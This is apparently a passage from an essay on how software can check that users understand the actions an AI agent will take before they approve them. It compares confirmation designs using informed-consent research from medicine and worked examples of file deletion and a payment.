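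*The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011) challenges the view that consent to clinical research is valid only if it is an autonomous authorization. On the fair transaction view, validity depends roughly on whether the person asking for consent treated the other person fairly, for example by giving honest information and not applying pressure. Consent can then be valid even if the person giving it misunderstood something. Beauchamp defended the older view again in Bioethics Today's *The Idea of a "Standard View" of Informed Consent*, describing autonomous authorization as the basic meaning of informed consent.

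The fair transaction view makes sense for the shop in the toner example. The shop received a valid mandate, sent the goods ordered and had no way of knowing that the user owned a different printer. If shops had to bear the cost of every misunderstanding between users and their agents, they would have good reason to refuse orders from agents.

Unlike the shop, the agent's provider chose what the preview would show and can test how often people misunderstand it. If its tests show that most users miss a certain kind of error, it would be unfair for the provider to rely on their approval when that error causes a loss. The same mandate could therefore be strong evidence for the shop but much weaker evidence for the provider. AP2's records could support that distinction, but only if liability rules make it.

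### Asking the user to state the effect

A company that wants evidence of understanding has to ask for more than a click. These designs ask for different things, here applied to the deletion of the invoice drafts:

| Design | What the bookkeeper does | How she could pass without understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Typed confirmation | Types "delete 41 files" | Copies the words from the screen |
| Repeating back by the agent | Confirms the agent's summary of her request | Accepts a vague summary |
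| Stating the effect | Writes what will happen in her own words | Rephrases the plan |
| Predicting a case | Decides whether a particular file will go | Guesses correctly |

Typed confirmation makes an accidental click unlikely, but it mostly tests whether the user can copy text. Having her state the effect is a harder test, though she could write "it deletes drafts older than a year" while assuming that age is measured from the invoice date. A program that compared her answer with the plan would probably accept it, because both contain the same ambiguity.

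The software could reveal the misunderstanding by asking about a particular file, such as whether the agent will delete the Lindqvist draft from August 2025. It could check her answer against the dry run, so it wouldn't need a language model to judge what she writes. If she says no because the job is still open, she will find the problem before the agent deletes the file.

Choosing which files to ask about is difficult because the software can't identify the ones that matter to her, so it might have to pick some at random. If six of the 41 files should stay and the software asks about three, the chance that it asks about at least one of the six is about 39%. With five questions, the chance is about 57%. For a list this short, she might do better to read all the names.

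Medical researchers have tried similar checks. Flory and Emanuel (2004), in *Interventions to Improve Research Participants' Understanding in Informed Consent for Research*, reviewed 42 trials of ways to help people understand the studies they were joining:

| Method | Trials with a significant improvement |
|---|---|
| Testing people and giving feedback | 5 of 5 |
| Longer discussion | 3 of 5 |
| Improved consent forms | 6 of 15 |
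| Video or other multimedia | 3 of 12 |

Testing with feedback did best, but Flory and Emanuel warn that people may have only memorized the answers. That is another reason to ask users about a new case instead of the wording of the plan. The trials also involved decisions people make once, with time to talk, whereas a user may have to approve many actions in a day.

No trial seems to have tested agents that accept an approval only if the user correctly states what the action will do. Ghosh et al. and Hossain et al. asked participants questions but didn't use the answers to decide whether an approval should count.

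Faden and Beauchamp suggest a way to compare such rules. Other things being equal, a consent rule is better if it leads to more informed consents, turns away fewer people who do understand, and accepts fewer approvals from people who don't. Suppose 100 people want to approve a deletion, and 60 of them understand it. These invented numbers compare two rules:

| | Click "approve" | Answer a question first |
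|---|---|---|
| Understood, and the software accepted the approval | 60 | 54 |
| Understood, but the software turned them away | 0 | 6 |
| Didn't understand, but the software accepted the approval | 40 | 8 |

The question greatly reduces uninformed approvals, but at first it also reduces informed ones. If ten of the 32 people who fail because they didn't understand the list then reread it and understand it, informed approvals rise to 64. The question is then better on two of the three standards and worse on one. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm an uninformed approval does compared with turning away someone who understood.

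For the $8,000 transfer, a thirty-second question costs $0.25 of the bookkeeper's time. With the earlier figure of a 2% chance of a flaw, the question would pay for itself if it raised her chance of catching the flaw by about a sixth of a percentage point and caused no extra mistaken refusals. Asking the same question before every file search would waste her time. Biometric Update reports that Ryan Galluzzo of the US standards agency NIST warned against "consent exhaustion" at the same conference. Faden and Beauchamp similarly ask whether medical procedures with minimal risk should need consent at all.

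The software should also keep the wrong answers. If 30 of 100 users think a deletion is based on the invoice date, the company has good evidence that its preview is misleading. If the record contained only the final approvals, all 30 would appear to have understood.
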